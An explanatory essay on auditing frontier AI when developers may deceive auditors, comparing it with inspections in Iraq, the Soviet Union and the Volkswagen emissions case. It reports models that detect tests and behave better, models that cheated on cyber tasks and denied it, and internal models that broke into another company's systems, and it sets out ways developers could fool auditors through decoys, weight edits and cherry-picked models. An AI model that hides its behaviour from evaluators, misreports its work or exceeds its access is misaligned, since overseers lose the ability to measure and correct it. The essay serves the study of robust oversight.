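# Auditing AI models when the developer may be trying to deceive the auditor

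## What an audit must establish, and what changes if the developer may cheat

In an AI audit, an independent outside party examines an AI model and usually the company that built it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the auditor two jobs: verifying what a developer claims about safety and security, and measuring the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both jobs require information the public does not have. They write about "frontier" AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in existence.

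Demand for such audits has grown faster than agreement on what they involve. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites an Illinois measure, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A White House accord of 29 September 2026 also calls on developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord does not specify who qualifies for the work or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in the matter, but the journalist Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, also reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit.

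Auditors depend on the developer for nearly everything they examine, including the model, the documents, the staff they interview and often the computers that run the tests. This is a nuisance when the developer is honest but careless, and a much bigger problem when the developer is adversarial, meaning that it deliberately arranges its model, records or premises so that the audit reaches a false conclusion.

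### What there is to examine

A large AI model is stored as a very big file of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model does. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly so that the model's outputs score better on some measure. Developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, so a company has more than one version of a model. Brundage and colleagues list checkpoints, internal research models, preview builds for partners and versions tuned for particular customers, which may all exist at once.

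A model responds to a prompt by running a long calculation that combines the prompt with the model's weights. The intermediate numbers in that calculation, called activations, change with the prompt, while the weights stay fixed. A person can't tell what either means just by looking at the numbers. Interpretability is the set of methods for inferring from them what a model represents or aims at.

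An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts and read the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the weights and activations. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural evidence, uses four levels of access: behavioural, documentation, grey-box (some of the internals) and white-box. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, is useful evidence, but the model produces it in the same way as any other output.

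Auditors have reason to look inside a model, because black-box tests cover only the prompts that somebody thought to try, and it is hard to build a general understanding of a system from those tests alone. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds that good behaviour is more reassuring when the auditor also knows the reasons behind it. But developers worry, with some justification, that anyone with access to the weights might steal them.

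### What an auditor may have to confirm

Developers make several kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence.

- What the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, gives the example of a claim that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development".
- What the model aims at. A developer may claim that its model does not deceive the people it works for in pursuit of some goal of its own.
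- How the developer trained it. The claim might be a figure for the computing power that went into training.
- That safeguards work. Anthropic has systems that monitor the AI agents it uses internally. In March 2026 the evaluation organisation METR attacked a subset of them for three weeks and found several unknown vulnerabilities, as Charnock and colleagues recount.
- That no other model exists. A developer may state that it has carried out no training run above an agreed size beyond those it declared.

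One success refutes the claim that a model cannot do something, but a thousand failures don't prove it, because a better prompt might have worked. Claims about a model's aims are harder still to establish, because a model with bad aims may give the same answers as one with good aims for as long as the test lasts. Work on the audited model provides no evidence about whether the developer has other models. An auditor may therefore examine the most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company, an error Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". The findings about the examined system may be true and still mislead anyone who takes them as a verdict on the company.

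### Four sources of error

An audit can reach a wrong conclusion because of an honest mistake, selective disclosure, deliberate design by the developer, or deception by the model itself. Much of the confusion about what audits can do comes from failing to distinguish these causes.

Honest mistakes are common, and auditors have decent tools for finding them. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outside assessors who re-run a developer's tests often find coding errors, unnoticed bias in the scoring, or results that shift with small changes of wording. Outsiders cannot always tell whether a mistake was honest. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm under study changed without notice. It also mentions platforms that delayed data they had promised, or provided data with errors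 that undermined published research.

A developer can mislead an auditor through selective disclosure without making a false statement. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes one form, soft manipulation, in which the developer trains many candidate models, picks the one that will look best to the auditor, and doesn't disclose the search. Because the developer hasn't altered the chosen model's parameters, an auditor who repeats the training with the full code and data will get the same model and find nothing wrong. Pre-registration can expose this kind of manipulation. The developer files its search plan beforehand, and the auditor uses the code and data to check that the disclosed model resulted from that plan.

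In deliberate design, the developer goes further and builds something false. It may edit a model's parameters by hand after training, which *Adversarial Multiplicity* calls hard manipulation. Queries alone will not reveal the edit, but an auditor with both the training data and the code can find it. The developer may also show the auditor a decoy, or build a model that behaves differently under test. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) borrows a term from vehicle-emissions law for this last case. It defines a defeat device as something that detects the test and triggers a concealed change of behaviour, creating a gap between test and ordinary use that favours the tested party. Under this definition, the device meets the test's stated criterion, such as a score, but defeats its intended purpose, which is an accurate measurement.

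That definition doesn't specify who put the device there. An engineer may have installed it, or it may have emerged in training without anyone wanting it, in which case the model is the deceiver. This is the best documented of the four problems in current systems. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result (evaluation awareness). Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Written reasoning also shows only some of a model's evaluation awareness. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, evaluation awareness appeared in the text at a rate of 0.8%, while the rate of unspoken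 awareness, measured with tools that read the activations, was 6.5%.

Asking the model does not settle much either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, and most would not admit to cheating afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Transluce, a non-profit lab, kept its tasks the same and varied only who the user appeared to be. Krywko writes that models answered somewhat more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but newer models' reasoning no longer showed that they had recognised the user.

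### Why a method does not carry over

Replication works against honest mistakes because the developer also wants to know the right answer, but if the developer discloses results selectively, replication only reproduces the flattering result.

Methods for catching a deceptive model are also less reliable when the developer may be deceiving the auditor. Apollo Research asks developers to give outside evaluators raw reasoning text, activations and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer has an internal tool that suppresses a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants evaluators to have an equivalent tool. These requests are sensible if the developer and the auditor are on the same side, but if the developer is the suspect, it is supplying both the evidence and the tools for reading it. Apollo also argues that training changes a model's outputs more easily than it suppresses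 a signal in the activations. That is plausible for ordinary safety training, which targets outputs, but a developer who wants to fool the auditor could target the activations directly. Experiments are needed to find out whether that works.

In Krywko's article, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. This may catch a model that behaves differently when tested. But the method has the same problem, because a developer that controls the servers can choose which model answers the auditor and which conversations enter the sample.

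Even if an auditor could prove that the tested model is the one customers use, this would only rule out a decoy. The model could still recognise tests and behave differently during them. If the auditor finds a gap between behaviour in testing and in deployment, the gap alone does not show whether the developer or the training process caused it.

### Whether any developer has done this

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public case of a frontier developer shaping a model's internals to fool an auditor. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* opens with the closest example, from April 2025. Meta submitted a model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by head-to-head comparisons, and it briefly reached second place. The Llama-4 Maverick that Meta released was a different model. LMArena said Meta had interpreted the submission policy differently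 than LMArena expected. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and revised its rules.

This falls well short of a developer deceiving an auditor. LMArena is a leaderboard and had no access to internals, the label did say "Experimental", and the difference was in which model answered the queries. Still, a large developer presented one model for measurement and shipped another. Academic work has shown that more direct methods are feasible. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* cites demonstrations that a provider can doctor a model's explanations to hide discrimination and alter selected outputs to deceive a black-box auditor.

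The clean record is weak evidence of good conduct. Charnock and colleagues find that most outside evaluations have tested checkpoints through an external interface. Because hardly any outsiders examine a model's internals, developers have so far had little reason to doctor them, and any developer that did would have been unlikely to be caught.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit gives. At each level, the auditor keeps the access from the levels below and gains more. They offer their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty", and their dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon after January 2026.

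| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation; basic safeguard failures | Capabilities that need skilled prompting; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now |
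| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; computing records; interviews across several functions | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked evaluation results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
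| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; material misrepresentation | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware supply | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; several independent teams; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

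The important distinction is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence but assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Audits at these two levels can find errors but are unlikely to find fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, so a company could fully meet the recommended standard even though its auditors assumed it was acting in good faith.

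In the sample conclusion for AAL-2, the auditor has reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure. An adversarial developer could make both true of a model it had picked for the audit. AAL-2 is meant to catch cherry-picked evaluation results, but by the analysis in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, cherry-picked models get past even an auditor who has both the data and the code, unless the developer registered its search in advance.

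AAL-3 is much stronger, partly because it includes compute accounting, which tracks computing power to find undeclared training. Its auditors still have to assume that their monitoring works as intended and that at least one of them is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party who believed the company would exploit any opening would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. Only AAL-4 starts from the assumption that the developer cheats. They call its assurance "treaty-grade", a standard they took from arms control with a possible US–China agreement on AI safety in mind.

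### Whether AAL-4 is still out of reach

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They do not appear to have revised that judgement since. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) still describes the scale as they first presented it.

Auditing practice has advanced, but mostly at the lower assurance levels. The two assessments in which outsiders worked inside a frontier company in 2026 went deeper than an external interface allows, but they were short. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's monitoring. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had six days to investigate an incident in which internal models had broken into another company's systems, and Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved. AAL-3 calls for several years and the authority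 to examine any system. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host such assessments, and Anthropic's has committed to an ongoing arrangement, which would provide the continuity AAL-3 requires if it happens.

There has been more progress on secure enclaves, hardware that shields a computation from the machine's operator. As of January, tests of them had covered only small systems outside production. On 27 August Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and describes the procedure. The parties first used hardware attestation, a signed statement of what the machine will run, to approve the code. The encrypted test questions and the model's weights then went into the enclave, and only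 AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, decrypted and graded the answers to its own questions.

So an auditor tested a commercial model without being able to copy its weights, and the developer could not see the questions. This is a real advance since January, but it covers only one model, on one occasion, and Google had agreed to put that model forward. AAL-4 would also require continuous checks on all the systems that matter for risk, separate audit teams with no shared dependencies, unannounced visits, and destructive testing of hardware samples to look for tampering. Nothing that developers or auditors have made public by December 2026 comes close to that combination, so the judgement that AAL-4 is infeasible still holds.

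## How inspectors were deceived in Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Volkswagen case

The "treaty-grade" standard behind AAL-4 comes from arms control, where inspectors have had to work against governments that lied to them. Iraq and the Soviet Union both hid weapons programmes from visiting experts in the early 1990s. In product testing, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met the US emissions limit in the official test but exceeded it many times over on the road. In each case, enough of the truth came out that we can compare what the inspectors saw with what was there. These cases are a skewed sample, because they include only deceptions that were discovered.

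### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and any missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Iraq had to declare what it possessed. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the declarations and supervise the destruction of the weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would handle the nuclear programme. The inspectors could enter any site, declared or not, without notice. They could also remove documents, take samples, interview staff and photograph the country from the air. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996), written by one of the former inspectors, calls this the most intrusive international inspection regime ever implemented.

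Iraq's first declarations, in April 1991, were partly true. *Deception Activities*, a chronology that the Federation of American Scientists compiled largely from UN documents, reports that Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and kept back 85. Iraq declared 38,000 chemical munitions and kept back 46,000, and it declared no biological weapons. The inspectors therefore had real missiles and shells to count and destroy, which probably made the declarations more believable than a flat denial would have been.

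Iraq organised its concealment from the start. A document dated 4 April 1991 gives Al Atheer, a plant for designing and making a nuclear weapon, instructions from a "high-level Committee" on how to hide the plant's work. UNSCOM cited the document in a 1998 briefing, which appears in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008).

Iraqi workers reached many sites before the inspectors. At the Tuwaitha nuclear centre they levelled a test facility for uranium enrichment and covered the ground with soil. Elsewhere they poured concrete over characteristic features and painted floors so that samples would show nothing. Two weeks before the first biological inspection, in August 1991, they tore down buildings at the Salman Pak laboratory that had survived the wartime bombing. They crushed a steel chamber used for inhalation tests, dumped it several kilometres away and burned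 the records.

Iraq's deception failed once, early on. US analysts had seen large saucer-shaped objects in satellite images but could not tell what they were. In June 1991 a human source helped the IAEA identify them as electromagnets for enriching uranium, using a method from the 1940s that most American photo analysts had never seen in use. Iraq put the magnets on trucks, drove them to a barracks and kept the inspectors out until the trucks had gone. US satellites then tracked the trucks to a military site at Fallujah. The inspectors arrived as the convoy was pulling out and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Nine days later Iraq declared a nuclear programme.

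Iraq also decided that summer to destroy many of its hidden weapons in secret. It admitted this only in March 1992, and in 1997 it conceded that it had kept no written or visual records. Inspectors therefore lacked evidence that the weapons were gone, and could not distinguish a missile part that Iraq had blown up from one that it had moved. Some parts had been moved, and tools for making missile engines, supposedly destroyed, had been kept for months at an army officer's villa.

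The first surprise visits to undeclared sites were very productive, but after 1992 the inspectors repeatedly found nothing at suspect buildings. Tucker attributes this partly to Iraqi spying. Agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones, listened to their radio traffic and placed people on UNSCOM's staff in Baghdad. Iraq also received some warning officially, because helicopter flights to distant sites required 15 hours' notice so that it could stand down its air defences. The UN had a culture of open exchange and was slow to see the problem, but it eventually set up secure rooms and restricted access to inspection reports. Until then, an empty building could mean either that the tip was wrong or that Iraq had learned of the visit and cleared the site.

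When inspectors proved a declaration false, Iraq admitted what they had proved and little more. Tucker calls this pattern "cheat and retreat". Iraqi officials tried to work out how much the inspectors knew and wrote the next declaration to fit, so the declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. A match between the two was therefore no longer evidence that the declaration was complete. In response, UNSCOM and the IAEA stopped revealing everything they knew.

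### A weapons plant presented as a civilian factory

Iraq built Al Hakam, a fermentation plant in the desert about 80 kilometres south-west of Baghdad, to produce biological weapons. In May 1991 Iraq declared it a civilian facility that would produce vaccines or single-cell protein, and later claimed to be making animal feed and a bacterial pesticide there.

UNSCOM first inspected the Al Hakam plant in September 1991 and went back in 1992, 1993 and 1994. *Examples of lessons learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM, lists what the inspectors noticed. Air defence units surrounded the site, some of the buildings looked like bunkers, and Iraq had built the plant in a hurry. Some of the equipment had come from other sites, and the economic case for making animal feed there was weak. The inspectors suspected that Al Hakam was meant to be the next stage of a weapons programme,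 but found no evidence that Iraq had already used it for one.

The inspectors were reassured by negative results from the one laboratory that analysed samples from the equipment. The plant also had very little biological containment, the barriers that stop germs from escaping, and the inspectors assumed that nobody would grow dangerous bacteria without it. UNMOVIC points out that they were some of the best specialists in the field. But they were applying their own countries' safety standards, and Iraq was willing to take risks with its workers that those standards ruled out.

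Purchase records gave UNSCOM evidence of Iraq's deception that four years of visits had not. Foreign suppliers told UNSCOM that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria are cultured. UNSCOM could account for 22 tons. Iraq said the missing 17 tons had gone to four regional clinics for medical tests, and that all four had burned down in riots after the war. According to Tucker, this explanation failed because Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of such medium a year, and the imports did not include the types that hospitals use most. Tucker adds that medium spoils soon after the package is opened, so hospitals buy it in packs of a kilogram or less, whereas Iraq had bought it in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

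In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents at Al Hakam. It later admitted producing thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin, and UNSCOM demolished the plant in June 1996.

The foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah is in some ways a more worrying example, because its civilian purpose was genuine. A foreign company had built it to make vaccine, and Iraq then used it to produce a biological agent on a large scale. Inspectors who visited from 1991 to 1995 recognised that the equipment could produce weapons agents, but they saw that Iraq had not modified the original design and concluded that the site was legitimate. They took no samples before 1995. UNMOVIC judges that such a conversion is difficult to detect if it is brief and needs only minor adjustments.

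### From searching sites to investigating the concealment

By June 1995 UNSCOM was ready to consider moving the missile and chemical cases from investigation to routine monitoring. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's military industries and was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan. When UNSCOM's chairman met him there, Kamel recognised the chairman's interpreter as a spy he had planted.

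Iraq now expected Kamel to talk. On 20 August an Iraqi general invited the chairman to a farm that he said belonged to Kamel, where a locked chicken house contained boxes with well over half a million pages of weapons documents. Iraq claimed that Kamel had hidden them there without the government's knowledge. But UNSCOM said aerial images showed nothing stored at the farm before Kamel left and containers arriving the day after. Defectors added that Iraqi officials had first sorted the papers into those to hand over and those to keep.

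Kamel's defection deserves only part of the credit it usually gets for exposing Iraq's biological programme. In July, a month before he defected, Iraq had admitted producing biological agents at Al Hakam, under pressure over the growth medium figures. But it still denied having put the agents into weapons, and it admitted to the work at Al Dawrah only after Kamel had left.

UNSCOM concluded from the episode that finding another crate of parts would not show that the concealment programme had stopped, because it had run at a senior level for more than four years without the inspectors detecting it. From spring 1996 the inspectors therefore investigated the concealment itself: who gave the orders, which security units guarded the material and how it moved around the country. In March 1997 one team visited 17 sites for this purpose.

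Iraq said that about ten truckloads of missile equipment had gone to Al Alam, a dry riverbed north of Tikrit, in July 1991 to be destroyed. UNSCOM established that more than 100 vehicles were at the site in the first week of that month and stayed until 18 July. It found no sign of destruction there until 22 July, after the vehicles had dispersed. Searches of government offices turned up no paperwork for a movement of that size, but UNSCOM learned that convoys under the Special Security organisation could pass checkpoints without paperwork.

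This was good evidence that Iraq's account was false, though it didn't reveal where the material went. UNSCOM described the results of its concealment inspections as circumstantial and inconclusive. Iraq blocked or delayed many of the inspections, and they caused serious confrontations. Inspectors left the country in December 1998 with the question unresolved.

The inspections still constrained Iraq. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concludes that monitoring deterred Iraq from resuming banned work, and that Iraq resumed prohibited missile projects only after the inspectors left. This somewhat overstates the effect, since UNSCOM's 1998 briefing describes secret missile work in 1993 and 1994 and an illicit purchase of guidance equipment that was discovered in November 1995. But Iraq produced no more chemical weapons after 1991, and the projects it attempted were small compared with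 those before the war.

### How the VX investigation combined different kinds of evidence

VX is a nerve agent, and in 1991 Iraq said that it had only researched it in the laboratory. Five years later it declared that it had made 3.9 metric tons of VX and 60 tons of the key chemicals for producing it, and had acquired some 650 tons of other ingredients. No single discovery forced this change. UNMOVIC describes how UNSCOM assembled the case from sources that each answered a different question:

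- Procurement data revealed large purchases of ingredients. They established what Iraq could have made. Former suppliers confirmed the figures.
- Document searches produced some records of VX work, which tied the purchases to an actual project.
- Interviews with Iraqi scientists exposed gaps in the official declarations.
- Defectors supplied information about loading VX into weapons, which the purchases could not have shown.
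- Chemical samples contained the compounds that VX leaves behind as it breaks down.

Inspectors found traces on production equipment only in 1997, after they knew that Iraq had made VX and which plant it had used. They needed the paper trail to know where to sample. UNMOVIC advises taking samples routinely from the beginning, before anyone has a specific suspicion.

Laboratory results can be contested, as they were for Iraq's missile warheads. Inspectors looked over the remains of Iraq's special warheads in 1992 but did not sample them thoroughly until 1998. One national laboratory then found breakdown products of VX on the fragments, and Iraq disputed the result. UNSCOM sent further fragments to three laboratories. All three found a decontamination compound, and one found a possible trace of a nerve agent, though not necessarily VX. UNMOVIC later required at least two outside laboratories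 to analyze every sample, with one portion going to Iraq and another held in reserve.

Inspectors eventually proved that Iraq had hidden a VX programme, but they could not determine how much VX it had made or what became of it. Iraq had destroyed the material and the records in 1991, and UNMOVIC still listed VX as unresolved in 2003.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and was one of the three governments responsible for administering it. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation under the Ministry of Health that used medical and industrial work as cover for weapons research. The treaty had no inspection procedures, so Soviet officials only had to deny the programme. When anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, they blamed tainted meat.

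Britain and the United States collected a good deal of intelligence on the Soviet biological weapons programme during the 1980s but did not act on it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme's scale. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits that followed, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that it took this defection to get the attention of senior policymakers. Most of what the public knows about the visits comes from his account, because the official reports remain secret.

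The Soviet leadership knew what Pasechnik could reveal. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents internal documents from the following months. In December 1989 officials decided to keep to the story about Sverdlovsk. In January the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans, and the defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the country had said before. The ministry withdrew the idea a day later. The British and American ambassadors formally protested in May 1990, and the Politburo member in charge of military industry then sent Mikhail Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that officials were lying to each other and to their own president as well as to foreigners. The leaders of an organisation may therefore make false statements that they believe to be true.

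Gorbachev agreed to let British and American experts visit Biopreparat sites. The two sides then had to agree on which sites the experts would visit, how long they would stay, how many would come, and what they could record. The Soviet side also had to supply outlines of the sites beforehand. Kelly writes that these negotiations gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and to prepare "legenda" (cover stories) for each institute.

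The visits took place in January 1991, at four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk the hosts kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and the main aerosol test chambers, citing quarantine rules that Kelly considers spurious. The hosts and visitors also argued over access to another chamber, built for explosive tests. At Koltsovo a member of the technical staff admitted that the institute was working on smallpox. Senior officials then denied this but could not explain why the virus was there. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts described test chambers as agricultural equipment and said milling machines were for grinding salt.

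The visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived, but had no proof. They could not work with documents, the hosts resisted sampling, and there was too little time to pursue anything in detail. They did know from Pasechnik what the rooms were for. Without such a baseline, it is hard to tell what a milling machine is used for.

In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted that the former Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the treaty. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Yeltsin had ordered an inquiry into the Leningrad institute. When it met in November, the British and American observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators looked on. The inquiry reported that nothing untoward was going on.

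British and American teams visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994. Two of the facilities shared their grounds with other organisations of concern. Russia insisted on defining each site by its legal boundaries, so the visitors could enter the neighbouring buildings only if they gave up another site on their list. They still saw large-scale production areas in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers and space for weapons-filling lines at three of the four facilities.

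The arrangement then broke down for several reasons. The Soviet side had asked for return visits since 1990, and Kelly regards this demand as the first step in the loss of confidence, because it moved attention from Soviet conduct to Western sites. Russian teams visited two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its trade secrets that it let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Meanwhile, Russia refused access to its military biological sites, and its October 1994 account of the past programme fell well short of what the other two governments expected. The process had ended by 1996, with a last letter from the Russian foreign minister left unanswered.

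Biopreparat was on the edge of the programme, and the military institutes at the centre never opened to outsiders. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that they were still closed and that Russian officials had gone back to calling the programme defensive. The visits did confirm what Pasechnik had said about the places he knew. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who had helped host the 1991 visits, also defected and confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived the visitors. But Western experts continued to disagree about whether the programme was active, dormant or finished.

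### Volkswagen's defeat device

A manufacturer must show that a car meets limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx) before selling it in the United States. The test runs the car through a published sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run at speed while standing still. The manufacturer must also describe every device that changes how the emissions controls work.

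Around 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were developing a diesel engine for the American market. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, their supervisors realised that they could not build one that both met the new NOx limit and appealed to buyers, so they had software written to recognise the official test sequences. During a test the car ran in what the engineers called "dyno mode" and met the limit. Otherwise it ran in "street mode", with much weaker emissions controls, and produced up to 35 times the permitted NOx. The company described its emissions technology to regulators in detail but did not mention this software.

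Some engineers objected, and in November 2006 they took the matter to the head of engine development, who decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 cars began to break down on the road, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in dyno mode for too long, which strained the exhaust system. Supervisors told them to destroy the document they had used to explain the problem. The engineers then improved the defeat device by making cars start in street mode and switch to dyno mode only when the software recognised a test. They also made the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it when a car is on rollers.

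The discovery came from outside the regulatory system. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to find out how diesel cars performed in everyday driving. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, puts the budget at about $69,000 and says that "serendipity played a major role".

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them over five routes in California that covered motorways, cities and hills. Two of the cars also took the official test on the state regulator's rollers. The NOx limit is about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

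| Car | NOx treatment | On the road | On the rollers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | Trap that stores NOx | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | Urea injection | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, under half the limit |
| C (another maker) | Urea injection | At or below the limit, except about 10 times over it on the hill route | Not tested |

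The team had checked the obvious innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. Engines produce more NOx when they start cold, but only the official test includes a cold start. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered the road figures. Car C showed that a diesel could stay within the limit in most ordinary driving. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they limited their conclusions to the three vehicles.

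California's regulator pursued the discrepancy the team had measured, but it took 16 months to get an admission from Volkswagen. Automotive Fleet reports that regulators repeatedly asked the company to explain the discrepancy and that, according to the criminal complaint, one of the managers who dealt with them knew the cause all along. The Los Angeles Times (2017) recounts that Volkswagen first denied using a defeat device, then admitted it in September 2015. The software was in nearly 600,000 cars in the United States. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy and obstruction of justice and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

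### Why this is the closest precedent for AI audits

Iraq and the Soviet Union hid things or lied about their purpose. Volkswagen gave the regulator the same cars it sold, but they behaved differently because they were being tested. A model trained to behave well only under audit could mislead auditors in the same way. Checking that it was the deployed model would not reveal the problem, just as checking that the test car matched those on sale would not have revealed Volkswagen's deception.

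The test was also predictable. Contag, Li and colleagues argue in *How They Did It* that regulators created the opportunity to cheat by treating the car as a black box and standardising the test. AI evaluations have the same weakness when a developer knows roughly what the questions will look like. After the scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it would add checks for defeat devices (Vehicle Service Pros, *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*, 2015).

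The method that exposed Volkswagen may be harder to use on AI. The researchers could test a car on a public road without the manufacturer knowing. Most frontier models run on the developer's own computers, where the developer can see every query, so an auditor would need the developer's cooperation or a convincing way to disguise the test as ordinary use. A model with public weights is more like a car, because auditors can run it themselves. NOx is also easy to measure, and these cars exceeded the limit on every route. An AI model with a hidden aim might act on it only in rare circumstances, so thousands of ordinary conversations might show no sign of it.

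Examining the engine software helped uncover possible cheating in the cars. Contag and colleagues analysed about 900 versions of the software, spanning eight years, and found a potential defeat device in more than 400. Engineers had written that software as explicit instructions, with conditions that an analyst could look for. Auditors can't search a model's weights in the same way, because the weights contain no such lines of code.

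### What the cases share, and where AI differs

Inspectors had reason to be suspicious long before they could prove anything. They saw the bunkers at Al Hakam in 1991 and heard about the smallpox at Koltsovo on their first visit. Each time, the host offered an innocent explanation that nothing at the site could rule out. The evidence that ruled it out came from sources the host didn't control, such as suppliers' sales records, defectors and measurements on a public road. An auditor who sees only what the developer provides would lack the kind of evidence that settled these cases.

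These deceptions took years to expose. Iraq kept its biological weapons production secret for four years under the strongest inspection powers on record. Biopreparat had existed for 16 years when Pasechnik defected, and Volkswagen confessed nine years after it decided to use the device. The deceptions involved many people, which gave them more chances to fail. UNSCOM eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians in Iraq's biological programme alone. Doctoring a model might take only a small team, which would leave fewer potential defectors.

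The largest difference in an AI audit is how quickly the developer can hide evidence. Iraq needed trucks, bulldozers and soldiers to hide its equipment. Satellites photographed the trucks, and the VX plant still carried chemical traces six years later. The Soviet Union had months to prepare four institutes for visitors and still left test chambers standing. A developer can copy a model's weights to another machine, alter them or delete them without moving anything a satellite could see. It could replace the model after an auditor arrives and restore the original that evening. Logs might record the change, but the developer normally keeps them. A day or two of notice left Russian facilities little time to hide a production line, but it would give a developer ample time to make these changes.

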